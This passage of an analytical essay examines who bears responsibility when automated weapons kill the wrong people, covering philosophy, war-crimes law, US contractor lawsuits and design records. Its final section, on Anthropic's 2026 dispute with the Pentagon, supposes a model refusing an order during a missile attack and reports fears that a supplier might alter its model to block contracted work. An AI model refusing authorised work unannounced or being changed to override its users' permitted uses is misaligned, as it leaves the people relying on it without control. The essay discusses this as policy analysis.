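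Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the same premise with a different argument, based on one of Sparrow's own analogies. Sparrow had compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not fully control but are too young to be fully responsible for them. Simpson and Müller answer that Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted and armed. Giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent, as is giving car keys to a learner and letting them drive off alone. On this view, a weapon's poor judgement makes the people who deploy it more responsible, at least if they know about it.

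Some writers would base responsibility on consent instead of control and foresight. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that an officer agree in advance to take the blame for whatever the weapon does, in exchange for a prestigious post. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard call a similar commitment a "moral gambit" in *A Moral Bind?* (2023). They would allow the use of an autonomous weapon only if someone had accepted responsibility for actions that nobody could predict or intend. Consent answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the officer, because the officer has volunteered. It also gives someone senior a strong reason to ask how the weapon fails. But promising to take the blame does not make the officer guilty, just as a loan guarantor who owes money is not the person who borrowed it.

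Sparrow considers the candidates one at a time and rules each out, but several people might each be partly responsible. *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS* (Oimann, 2023), a survey of the debate, cites Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, who argue that when many people each contribute a little to a harm, it is fitting to hold each of them to account to a small degree. This challenges the premise that nobody else could be responsible. Oimann warns that one person's responsibility does not cancel another's. For example, a manufacturer's duty to build a safe weapon doesn't settle whether the operator used it properly. Sharing responsibility also doesn't help if the designer, the commander and the operator all took every reasonable precaution, because then there is no fault to divide.

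Other critics deny that a responsibility gap makes a weapon wrong to use. Oimann cites Patrick Taylor Smith and Dan Saxon, who point out that wars already produce deaths for which nobody is responsible, and that people tolerate this with other complex weapons. Simpson and Müller compare weapons to bridges to explain when a gap might be acceptable. Engineers must build a bridge to a reasonable standard of reliability, which they call its "tolerance level", but it doesn't have to survive every conceivable flood. A driver who takes a seven-tonne lorry over a bridge with a five-tonne limit is to blame if it collapses, but nobody is to blame if the sort of rain that falls once in 300 years washes it away. In the same way, they argue, an autonomous weapon could kill some civilians without anyone being to blame. Their two conditions are that the weapon must put enemy civilians at less risk than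 an all-human force would, and that the risk must be as low as the technology allows.

Since Sparrow accepts that accidents happen, he and these critics disagree mainly about how many deaths are too many when no one is to blame. Simpson and Müller's conditions are also hard to check. An army can't tell from one death whether a weapon meets its standard, just as no one can tell from one patient's hallucinations whether a malaria drug is acceptably safe. The army would need to know how often the weapon wrongly kills civilians and how often soldiers do.

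Himmelreich's argument is the most useful of these for the weapons that armed forces have now, because somebody nearly always decides to field a weapon and can be asked to justify it. But that person will not always deserve blame, and a criminal conviction requires more than showing that someone owes an explanation.

### What prosecutors have to prove

The law of war crimes mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded. A crew that shoots down a friendly jet by mistake therefore normally answers to its own country's military law, which may punish carelessness. American military law, for example, makes neglect of duty an offence. War-crimes law becomes relevant when the victims are civilians, like the passengers of Iran Air 655.

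The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Prosecutors must ordinarily prove both intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, this means proving that the accused meant to cause it or knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. A soldier who honestly mistakes an airliner for a bomber does not know the target is civilian, and so lacks the necessary intent.

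Recklessness, which means consciously taking an unjustified risk, would cover more cases. A commander might know that a weapon often mistakes airliners for missiles and switch it on anyway, without wanting to hit one. Courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough. The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in 2003, when it convicted the general Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. In 2009 a pre-trial chamber of the International Criminal Court (ICC) interpreted the ICC's general rule as excluding recklessness.

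The legal scholar Marta Bo (2025) writes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that war crimes committed in the conduct of hostilities currently require direct intent, which rarely fits the unintended harm that AI is likely to cause. She expects the law to move towards standards based on knowledge and risk. She also expects more cases about omissions, because people who supervise a weapon mostly go wrong by failing to stop it.

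Accepting recklessness as sufficient for guilt would bring the crime closer to what people do wrong with these weapons. The main objection is that every commander who fires into an area with civilians puts civilian lives at some risk, and a loose standard could treat a bad judgement as the same kind of crime as a massacre. Courts could partly answer this objection by requiring proof that the accused knew of a substantial risk and had no good military reason to take it.

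Prosecutors can also use the doctrine of command responsibility, which makes superiors liable for failing to deal with their subordinates' crimes. They have to prove three things about the superior:

- effective control over the subordinates, meaning a real ability to prevent or punish their crimes;
- knowledge of the crimes, or a good enough reason to know;
- a failure to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

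Courts differ on what a superior must have known to be held responsible. The Yugoslavia tribunal required that the superior already have some information pointing to the crimes. The ICC's statute covers a military commander who "should have known", which makes it harder to escape liability by not asking.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, argues that command responsibility can't close the responsibility gap. Robots cannot form a criminal intention, so there is no underlying crime for the commander to prevent. Even if courts ignored that problem, commanders would often have no reason to expect a particular unlawful attack. They might be unable to stop one if communications failed or the weapon acted too fast, and punishing the robot afterwards would be pointless. Oimann's *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to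 Address Responsibility Gaps* examines whether the doctrine might still help, although it was designed for relations between people. The doctrine clearly still applies to human subordinates, such as a crew that deliberately turns an autonomous weapon on civilians.

### Four ways to shoot down an airliner

These rules produce different results depending on how a weapon fails. In each of the following hypothetical cases, an automated air-defence battery shoots down an airliner.

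Suppose a component breaks in a way nobody could have foreseen, and a missile battery launches a missile by itself even though the crew had maintained it properly. Nobody intended the attack or knew it would happen, so nobody committed a war crime, and there is no subordinate's crime for which the commander could be liable. Royakkers and Olsthoorn doubt that commanders are to blame for malfunctions, which seems right here. The commander would still have to explain why the battery was there and what precautions were in place. A crew member who had time to abort the missile and did not try would have more to explain.

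**A known defect left unrepaired.** The commander knows that the battery's IFF fails intermittently but leaves it in automatic mode near an air route without telling the crew. Even by Matthias's standard, it is fair to blame the commander, who knew of the danger and could have repaired the fault, changed the mode or warned people. A war-crimes conviction is less certain, though possible if recklessness were enough. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to prove the commander knew that an airliner would be hit in the ordinary course of events, which is doubtful if the fault appears twice a month. They could not rely on command responsibility, because a crew that knew nothing of the fault committed no crime. The most likely charge is neglect of duty under national law. The crew would share the blame if they had known about the fault and failed to report it.

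**A foreseeable miscalculation.** The manufacturer has disclosed that the classifier mistakes 1 airliner in 100 for a missile, and the commander switches the battery to automatic under a busy air route. If the errors are independent, the probability of misclassifying at least one of *n* airliners is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent for 100 airliners, 95 percent for 300 and more than 99.99 percent for 1,000.

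The commander can therefore be almost certain that the battery will shoot down an airliner before long. A prosecutor could argue, without relying on recklessness, that this counts as knowing that deaths will follow in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the commander aimed the battery at missiles and never directed an attack against civilians. The moral case against the commander is much simpler. Deploying the weapon there also fails Simpson and Müller's test, unless a human crew would have shot down more airliners.

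Suppose a screen falsely shows a missile and the operator, with one minute to decide, fires. An honest mistake rules out criminal intent, so whether the operator is to blame depends on what they could have checked. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had little information beyond the display, and their training discouraged doubt. The captain of the Vincennes, however, had the airliner's true altitude available on a read-out. Bo cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's term "forced error" for a human mistake that earlier problems in the system made inevitable. An operator can explain such a mistake, but the explanation will point to the people who designed the display, wrote the training or left the battery without communications.

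Sparrow raises a similar problem about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. He therefore doubts that requiring a person to approve each attack would be enough to avoid the gap.

### Does autonomy widen the gap?

Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful human control". The standard is contested, but the basic idea is that people must know enough about a weapon, and have enough power over it, to be responsible for its effects. The organisation expects criminal courts could convict operators and commanders only in rare cases, such as when they deliberately misuse the weapon. In other cases, victims would see nobody punished, and future commanders would have less reason to be careful. Paying victims without proving fault would help them financially, but Human Rights Watch says it would not punish anyone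 or give commanders more reason to be careful.

Bo was replying to a 2023 article in which the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller disputed this kind of argument. Heller pointed out that soldiers already kill civilians without committing a crime, for example when they attack a vehicle they sincerely believe is an enemy tank, or fire a normally reliable cruise missile that malfunctions. In his view, a gap created by autonomous weapons is a concern only if it is larger than the existing one. He finds the objection weak because he expects the weapons to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

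Bo agrees that a gap already exists but denies that it is inevitable. She thinks people too readily call a death a "mistake" when it results from several failures in the targeting process. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how responsibility can disappear between colleagues. The staff who estimate civilian casualties may feel the commander pushed them towards an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes the estimate was sound, and if a machine is involved, both can blame it too.

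Her second objection is that human and machine errors are hard to compare, because good figures for human errors are lacking and people and software increasingly make decisions together. Bo cites reporting by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli military used to mark people as targets in Gaza. One source said staff normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If the machine marked the wrong man and a person approved the strike in 20 seconds, it would be arbitrary to count the death as only a human error or only a machine error.

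Heller is right that it would be inconsistent to condemn autonomous weapons merely because some of their mistakes go unpunished. But fewer mistakes do not necessarily mean a smaller gap. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 100 civilians in a war, and someone is at fault for 60 of the deaths. Autonomous weapons in the same war would have wrongly killed 50, with someone at fault for 5. The weapons would have halved the number of wrongful deaths but raised the number for which nobody is at fault from 40 to 45. Many people would still choose the autonomous weapons, which suggests that the size of the gap should not be the only consideration.

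Heller and Human Rights Watch both rely on predictions because nobody has the real numbers, and courts have not tested either prediction. When Bo wrote in 2025, nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Human Rights Watch's case is strongest for weapons that nobody supervises. An operator who supervises a weapon has a duty to watch it and the power to stop it, even if they have little chance of noticing a problem.

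### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries more that the wrong person will be blamed than that nobody will be. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the nearest human takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the system and its makers. Some of her evidence comes from aviation. Bo quotes her as writing that automated systems took over more and more control of flight while responsibility stayed with the pilot. Bo finds a similar tendency in some accidents with autonomous vehicles.

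This might happen with weapons because the person at the console acts last, and the system may record exactly which button they pressed. The people who wrote a classification rule did so years earlier, perhaps in a secret document, and may have left the company.

The Tornado shootdown is a good test of Elish's pattern because two governments published their findings. The American investigation cleared the weapon's crew, and the British board traced most of the causes to other people's decisions. Under Elish's pattern, the crew would have taken most of the blame. Central Command's emphasis on the aircraft's failed IFF protected both the weapon's reputation and the crew.

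Two airmen died and nobody faced a penalty, although the British board could identify many of the decisions that had led to their deaths. The outcome therefore looks like a gap in punishment, and the nearest humans did not act as a crumple zone. This may be because the US military was investigating its own soldiers, who had followed its rules and training. An airline or a manufacturer may have more to gain from blaming a pilot.

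Elish's pattern fits the loss of the American F/A-18 somewhat better, because an Army board wanted to reprimand a tactical director who, by Hawley's account, had not meant to launch anything. But Central Command took no disciplinary action. The captain of the Gettysburg also took most of the blame for a failure that faulty software had contributed to, but he fits the pattern only partly, because he had more power than a console operator to find out about the faults. The nearest human clearly runs some risk of unfair blame, but these cases do not show that this usually leads to punishment.

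### What states owe

A state can be responsible for a wrongful attack even if no individual is guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it. A claimant does not have to name a guilty soldier, and has to prove that someone intended the harm only if the particular obligation requires it. Autonomy should make little difference to attribution, because the state's own forces chose to use the weapon.

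The claimant still has to prove a breach, which can be difficult. If a crew took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake, their government can argue that it broke no rule. Oimann lists state responsibility, strict liability and the law of civil wrongs among the practical arrangements that writers have proposed for closing the gap.

Rear Admiral Fogarty's inquiry into the downing of Iran Air 655 found no culpable conduct by any American, so a criminal case was never likely. But Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability.

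The families had waited more than seven years, and they depended on a government that was willing to sue. The settlement also did not establish who should have acted differently. But states can correct more of the causes than an individual defendant can. A government that expects to pay for such mistakes has a reason to order better screens, whereas convicting the captain would not have changed the large screens on other Aegis ships.

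## Can designers and manufacturers be held responsible?

In the 1970s, more than a decade before USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, engineers and officials were deciding what an Aegis crew would be able to see. The designers of every automated weapon make similar decisions, including how strong the evidence must be before the software labels a track hostile, what the weapon does if nobody touches a control, which faults set off an alarm, and which facts a busy operator has to search for. The moral case for holding designers responsible rests on these choices, because a crew can't undo most of them and may not know that anyone made them.

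Suppose, for example, that an air-defense battery's software estimates a probability *p* that a track is an enemy missile. If the battery holds its fire, a real missile will kill 30 people. If it fires at a friendly jet, it will kill the 2 people aboard. Firing costs fewer lives on average when 30*p* is greater than 2(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above 2/32, about 6 percent. A designer who sets the classification threshold there has built a battery that will fire at some tracks that are more than 90 percent likely to be friendly. If the other aircraft in the area are airliners with 290 people aboard, the same calculation gives a threshold of 290/320, or about 91 percent. Whoever sets the threshold is judging whose lives to risk and guessing what will be flying near the battery in a war that may be twenty years away.

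Royakkers and Olsthoorn think designers keep some responsibility even for a robot that learns, because the original programming still limits what it can learn to do. They also question Sparrow's view that designers are no longer responsible once they have told the buyer about a weapon's limitations. They say one could argue that putting a robot on the market is an unacceptable risk if it can't reliably tell civilians from soldiers. Sparrow's view seems right for a limitation that a commander can work around, such as poor performance in fog, but it is much less convincing for one that would matter almost anywhere the weapon might be used. A disclosure also has to reach the people who need it, and a crew may never see a warning in a contract file.

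### Many hands and one customer

Many people contribute to a design, which makes it hard to say how much responsibility each has. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Suppose an analyst lists the enemy missiles that a rule should cover, an engineer turns the list into software, a manager cuts a test to meet a deadline, and an official approves the result. If the rule later identifies a friendly jet as an enemy missile, each of them can truthfully say that someone else could have caught the mistake.

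A government that orders a weapon usually writes or approves the specifications, controls secret information about likely enemies, and may be the only customer. The manufacturer can therefore argue that it built what the government asked for. This defence is reasonable if the government understood and accepted the danger, but weak if the company knew about a danger and did not disclose it.

Responsibility is harder to assign after an accident when many people were involved, but an organisation can assign it beforehand. Royakkers and Olsthoorn quote Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson, who argue that a robot for which nobody can be held responsible is a poorly designed system of people and machines. A named official could sign for each threshold and default setting, along with the evidence for it. Signing wouldn't make that official the only person at fault, but it would give investigators a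 starting point.

### Ding on software that soldiers see too late

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding traces many accidents to the way armed forces buy software. In *Machine Failing*, he blames the late testing that Hawley also criticised, which is typical of the "waterfall" model. Ding expects late testing to cause accidents in three ways: interfaces are confusing because developers have not learned what operators need, hazards stay hidden because developers don't know how units use the equipment, and hazards that operators do find go uncorrected.

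Hawley told Ding that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money.

Ding compares his theory with the two explanations that dominate research on military accidents, Perrow's normal accidents and the high-reliability school.

| Explanation | Who makes the decisive choices | When | What sets off an accident |
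|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Contractors and senior procurement officials | When they write the requirements, often decades earlier | A predictable problem that nobody fixed |
| High-reliability organisations | The force that operates the system | After fielding, in training and daily operations | A mistake that operators fail to contain |
| Normal accidents | The force that operates the system | In the system's design and in its operation after fielding | An unexpected interaction between parts |

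He looked for evidence that only his theory predicts, such as a known weakness that did not make the system more complex and that better training could not have fixed. He also asked whether the buying process had caused the complexity or the operators' difficulties that the other theories use to explain accidents. To make the test harder, he chose accidents that other writers had used to illustrate those theories.

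His first case is the Vincennes. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which developed Aegis, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. In the mid-1970s he pushed for the display to show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, and he recalls "literally screaming" at his boss about it. The managers had some good objections, including limited space on the display, the risk of overloading operators and a radar beam that might blur the calculation. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the feature. By Jaffe's account, the Navy reviewed the requirements by reading a document and coming back for one meeting of a few hours. After the shootdown, Admiral Crowe asked engineers to look into much the same feature.

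Ding also cites a General Accounting Office report on the testing of Aegis and five other systems. Crews in the Aegis tests could work out roughly when and from where a mock attack would come. The report appeared three weeks after the shootdown, but the auditors had finished their interviews in March 1988, so hindsight could hardly have shaped the answers. Rear Admiral Fogarty's 153-page inquiry, by contrast, refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

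The second case is Patriot in 2003. Besides the two fatal shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it without hurting anyone. These three incidents made up a quarter of Patriot's 12 engagements in the war. The Defense Science Board found that the system's IFF had already performed poorly in training exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a fix. Ding attributes this to the manufacturer, Raytheon, following the waterfall model, which meant that evidence from users arrived after the important decisions had been made.

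The third accident Ding discusses is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain with an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, and later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. His fourth case, the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, had a better outcome. The US Air Force used software from Kessel Run, one of its own units, which repeatedly revises programs with the people who use them. Ding argues that this way of working reduced the risks.

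The Aegis evidence is the strongest, because someone with the right experience identified a specific gap before the accident. But it rests on one engineer's memory of an argument nearly fifty years ago, and the feature may not have saved the airliner, since the captain's adviser didn't look at the correct altitude displayed in front of him. An arrow on the large screens would probably have helped more than another number on a console. Ding's theory also has a wider problem. If late feedback is normal in American procurement, it also affected all the systems that did not shoot down a friendly aircraft, and one success in Kabul provides little basis for comparison.

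Ding also overstates his case on Dhahran when he says a better Army culture could not have prevented the disaster. The Army's project office already had the data it needed to warn every battery. But he does show that investigators who examine only the last few minutes before an accident will miss some of the people who could have prevented it.

### Why lawsuits in the United States usually fail

Suing the manufacturer seems an obvious way to examine those earlier decisions, but American courts have usually stopped such suits before anyone could test whether the weapon was defective. Royakkers and Olsthoorn favour legal liability because the developer knows the technology best, can best prevent harm, and has a reason to take care if it may have to pay damages.

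The main obstacle comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp*, decided in 1988. A Marine helicopter crashed during training and its pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, claiming that the escape hatch should have opened inward, although the government's contract required it to open outward. Injury claims of this kind normally rest on the law of an individual state. The Court held that federal law displaces state law when three conditions are met:

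1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The reasoning starts from the United States government's own immunity: people can sue it for many kinds of negligence, but not for policy judgements such as how to balance safety against performance in a helicopter. If they could sue the manufacturer for the same judgement, a jury would still be second-guessing the government, and the government would probably pay through higher prices. The third condition gives manufacturers a reason to report dangers but doesn't require them to look for any, so a company that never studied how tired operators read its display may have nothing to disclose.

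Koohi v. United States extended the protection to combat. Relatives of some of the people killed on Iran Air 655 sued the United States for negligently operating the Vincennes, and several companies for design defects in Aegis. The Ninth Circuit (1992), the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected the argument that judges can't review military operations at all, but dismissed both sets of claims. The government keeps its immunity for "combatant activities" in "time of war", and the court held that this covered an undeclared conflict and applied however carelessly the crew had acted.

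The companies had no immunity of their own, but the judges held that the same exception displaced the claims against them. They reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people the military directs force against, and that Aegis existed to protect American sailors. This is harsh on the passengers, who were targets only because of a mistake. The court treated them like enemy forces, so it never had to consider whether a better display would have saved them.

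On 29 January 1991, during the Gulf War, a Maverick missile from an American A-10 aircraft hit a Marine vehicle and killed six men. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co* (1993), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, their families claimed that a manufacturing defect had sent the missile off course. This claim differed from the one in *Boyle*, which dealt with designs the government had approved, because governments do not approve manufacturing defects. Judge Letts still dismissed the case, for three reasons.

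The judge's first reason was that federal law displaced the claim, both because the missile was a sophisticated weapon with no civilian equivalent and because the deaths occurred in combat. He worried that fear of lawsuits would slow wartime production, and thought the government could discipline a careless manufacturer by ending its contracts or prosecuting it. Second, the government had classified the missile's capabilities and the pilots' orders as state secrets, so the families could not prove their case and Hughes could not defend itself. Third, a trial would have to examine military strategy to rule out other causes of the deaths, and he considered strategy a question for the executive branch.

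The argument about wartime production is weak on the facts of the case. The court conceded in a footnote that, as far as anyone knew, manufacturers had made in peacetime all the American hardware used in the Gulf War. The secrecy argument is harder to answer. In *White v. Raytheon Company* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts relied on it alone to end a suit by the widow of Nathan White, a Navy pilot killed by a Patriot missile in 2003.

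Raytheon planned to argue that the Army had known and accepted that Patriot had difficulty identifying targets. The company also listed mistakes by the Army, including the operators' failure to check the data behind the symbol or order the missile to destroy itself in flight. Patriot's operators were not connected to an American radar aircraft that was correctly tracking White's jet as friendly. Judge Stearns accepted that the family could make an initial case from public information. But Raytheon needed the specifications and the rules of engagement to defend itself, and the Army said that releasing them would endanger national security. Stearns dismissed the suit "for reasons of state", so no court has tested whether Raytheon or the Army was more at fault.

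### What changed in 2026

In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court weakened much of the reasoning in these cases with its decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*. In 2016, a Taliban operative working for Fluor, which provided services at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, set off a bomb there. Winston Hencely, a soldier who confronted him, was permanently disabled, and the Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. A lower court threw out Hencely's suit because it arose from combat, but six of the nine justices disagreed. They held that *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do the very thing the suit is about. The combat exception protects the military's own decisions, so it can't shield a company that departed from its instructions.

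The decision concerns services at a base, and the majority does not mention *Koohi*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) concludes that the decision overrides the broader rules of other appeals courts, including two in Washington and the north-east.

Plaintiffs in a case like *Bentzlin* would probably benefit most, because a company that builds a missile wrongly has also departed from what the government ordered. The Court also repeated that *Boyle* generally gives no protection when the specifications did not address the defect. If the Navy never asked for a climb indicator, the families of the airliner's passengers might now use that omission against the manufacturer. The company would answer that the Navy had reviewed the requirements and approved the design without one. The families would still have to overcome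 the separate holding that nobody owed the passengers a duty of care.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, warned that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the Army, so a jury would have to judge military decisions. White v. Raytheon suggests he is right about how contractors will argue. But if courts dismiss every such case, nobody examines the contractor's decisions or the military's. Contractors are likely to rethink their risks and prices, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), and Congress could restore their protection by statute. The ruling also doesn't change the state secrets privilege, which may be enough to stop most suits over a weapon's software.

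### Could a prosecutor charge a programmer?

A programmer who secretly made a weapon attack civilians would be easy to prosecute for war crimes, but a programmer is far more likely to have written a careless rule. Carelessness is harder to prosecute because war crimes usually require intent, and a programmer who meant the software to recognise missiles did not mean it to hit an airliner.

Charging the programmer as an accomplice doesn't avoid this problem. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, an accomplice must generally have helped "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. If the crew fired because of an honest mistake, there was also no crime to assist.

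A second obstacle to holding designers responsible is the time between design and use. After a programmer finishes a rule, other people may rewrite the surrounding code, change the sensors and send the weapon somewhere nobody had planned for. If the rule then misclassifies an aircraft and someone is killed, the programmer can argue that these later decisions caused the death, and may be right.

The third obstacle is that a war crime has to be connected with an armed conflict. That connection is hard to make for software written in a peaceful suburb, years before the war, when the countries involved were on good terms. But distance from the battlefield is not a defence by itself. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq a chemical that it used to make mustard gas. He was selling to a country already at war, and the court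 found that he knew what the chemical was for.

Modern software could bring some programmers closer to van Anraat's position. An engineer may retrain a drone's classifier every few weeks during a war while receiving reports from the front. If those reports show that the drone keeps attacking ambulances and the engineer releases the next version unchanged, the obstacles of time and connection largely disappear. Intent would still be difficult to prove, but the engineer could no longer credibly claim that further attacks were unforeseeable. Ordinary national law may also apply where war-crimes law doesn't, for example if a company lies to the government about its test results.

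### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions that a system must meet for people to be responsible for what it does.

The tracking condition requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The battery that shot down the British Tornado responded poorly to those reasons. Its commanders cared whether an object was an enemy weapon, but its software responded to a flight profile and a missing radio reply, which a friendly jet could also produce. A person authorised the launch, so human authorisation alone doesn't satisfy the condition.

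Tracing requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. In the Tornado case, this knowledge was probably scattered. The people who wrote the criteria for anti-radiation missiles knew how broad the criteria were, and the crew knew that coalition aircraft were returning to base, but nobody at the console seems to have known both.

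Tracing is a useful test for a buyer, who can ask before signing a contract which person will understand the weapon well enough to answer for it. But an armed force could satisfy the test on paper by sending an officer on a short course, so it is worth having only if someone checks what the officer understands.

Even a well-chosen officer can't explain an engagement without evidence of what happened. A weapon's log would have to record at least the following:

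- Sensor inputs, in enough detail for investigators to run the classification again.
- The software version, including the exact state of any learned classifier, the thresholds and the firing mode.
- Faults, including those that came and went, like the IFF failures on the Gettysburg.
- What each screen displayed and which alarms sounded, since an operator may never have seen data that the computer held.
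- Human actions and spoken orders, with times from one accurate clock.

Designers have to include logging from the start, because commanders may distrust a recorder added later, as American commanders did with the Patriot missile system in 1991. Recording spoken orders matters too, because investigators of the USS Vincennes's downing of an airliner had detailed computer tapes but never settled why crew members reported that the plane was descending.

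Such logs could serve only to blame operators. A log can show to a fraction of a second when a lieutenant pressed a button, but not why someone at a design meeting decided against adding a climb indicator. An investigator who has only the log will trace the chain of decisions back to the console and no further. Armed forces could reduce this risk by keeping design records to the same standard, including who approved each threshold, which test results they had seen and which complaints users had made. An operator who faces discipline should have access to both sets of records. It would also help if someone other than the manufacturer or the operator's own commanders held them.

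### Paying victims and checking weapons first

In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argues that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war by their autonomous weapons, even if nobody caused the violations intentionally or recklessly. A "tort" is a wrong for which the remedy is usually money, so victims could be compensated without anyone being found guilty. Crootof later extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

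This fits the way these weapons fail, since a victim's family would not have to prove what a programmer was thinking. It also puts the cost on the party that chose to use the weapon and can afford to pay. But states would have to accept the rule, and the states that use such weapons most have the least reason to accept it. It would also do little for the families of friendly pilots such as Nathan White, because international claims are mostly for the other side's victims. The manufacturer would pay only if its own government recovered the money from it, which a contract could require.

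A national fund could compensate soldiers and civilians without anyone having to prove fault. The United States already has a similar fund for vaccine injuries, financed by a small tax on each dose. For weapons, the main advantage is that a family would not need the secret specifications that ended White's case. The drawback is that if every manufacturer paid the same rate, a careless one would pay no more than a careful one. Charging more for weapons with worse accident records would help, provided someone outside the company counted the accidents.

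Royakkers and Olsthoorn would require developers to assess a military robot's hazards before armed forces adopt it on a large scale, and to build in an emergency stop. They suggest the international safety standard for industrial robots as a model. The political scientist Armin Krishnan would go further and withdraw every robot of the same type after a fatal accident. Withdrawing them all makes sense if the fault is in software they share, but it could leave a base undefended during a war.

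Requiring certification before awarding a contract would let a government act when it has the most leverage, because companies are still competing and the design can still change. States must already review whether new weapons are lawful, but a certifier would ask more practical questions, such as whether ordinary soldiers notice when the classifier is wrong. Since a finished weapon may not exist before the contract is awarded, the certifier could start by examining a prototype and the company's methods, then examine the finished weapon before anyone fields it. A learned classifier would need another check after each significant retraining.

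In the United States, certification could make a manufacturer harder to sue over any danger that the certifier missed, because a certificate is good evidence that the government approved a precise design, which is the first condition of the *Boyle* defence. If the certifier relied on the company's own tests, the public would have no independent check on the design and might also find it harder to sue. Certification with independent tests and real users still looks more valuable than the other remedies, because it happens while the design can still change. A compensation fund would still be needed for the errors it missed.

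### A supplier that set its own conditions

A company can also refuse to sell its product for a use it doubts is safe. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, tried this in 2026. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reports that Anthropic was negotiating a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and wanted to keep safeguards against using Claude in autonomous weapons and for surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for "any lawful purpose", according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*.

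Anthropic argued that AI models are not reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not be able to limit military action. According to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026), government lawyers added that Anthropic's restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude, and might disable military systems during an operation.

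When Anthropic would not give way, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that could expose military systems to sabotage. The company sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different rules. Judge Rita Lin, in California, remarked in one ruling that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude". In a later ruling, in August 2026, she called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against a critic.

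In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" the company might alter Claude to stop it from doing work the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the rule depends on what a company does, not why. The decision lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

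Both sides have a point about design responsibility. If developers are responsible partly because they know the technology best, it would be odd to forbid them to act on what they know. Anthropic went further than the designer in Sparrow's argument, who discloses a limitation and leaves the decision to the buyer. But an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it defends the country. If a model refused an order during a missile attack, that would also be a new kind of failure, and the crew might have had no warning.

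The two sides could have addressed some of these concerns by writing the limits into the contract and testing how the model behaved when it reached them, so that nobody discovered a restriction in combat. That would not have settled who should decide whether a model is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon. If the Pentagon decides alone, it takes on more responsibility when the weapon fails, because its supplier had told it the technology was not ready.

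## What should the interface show the operator?

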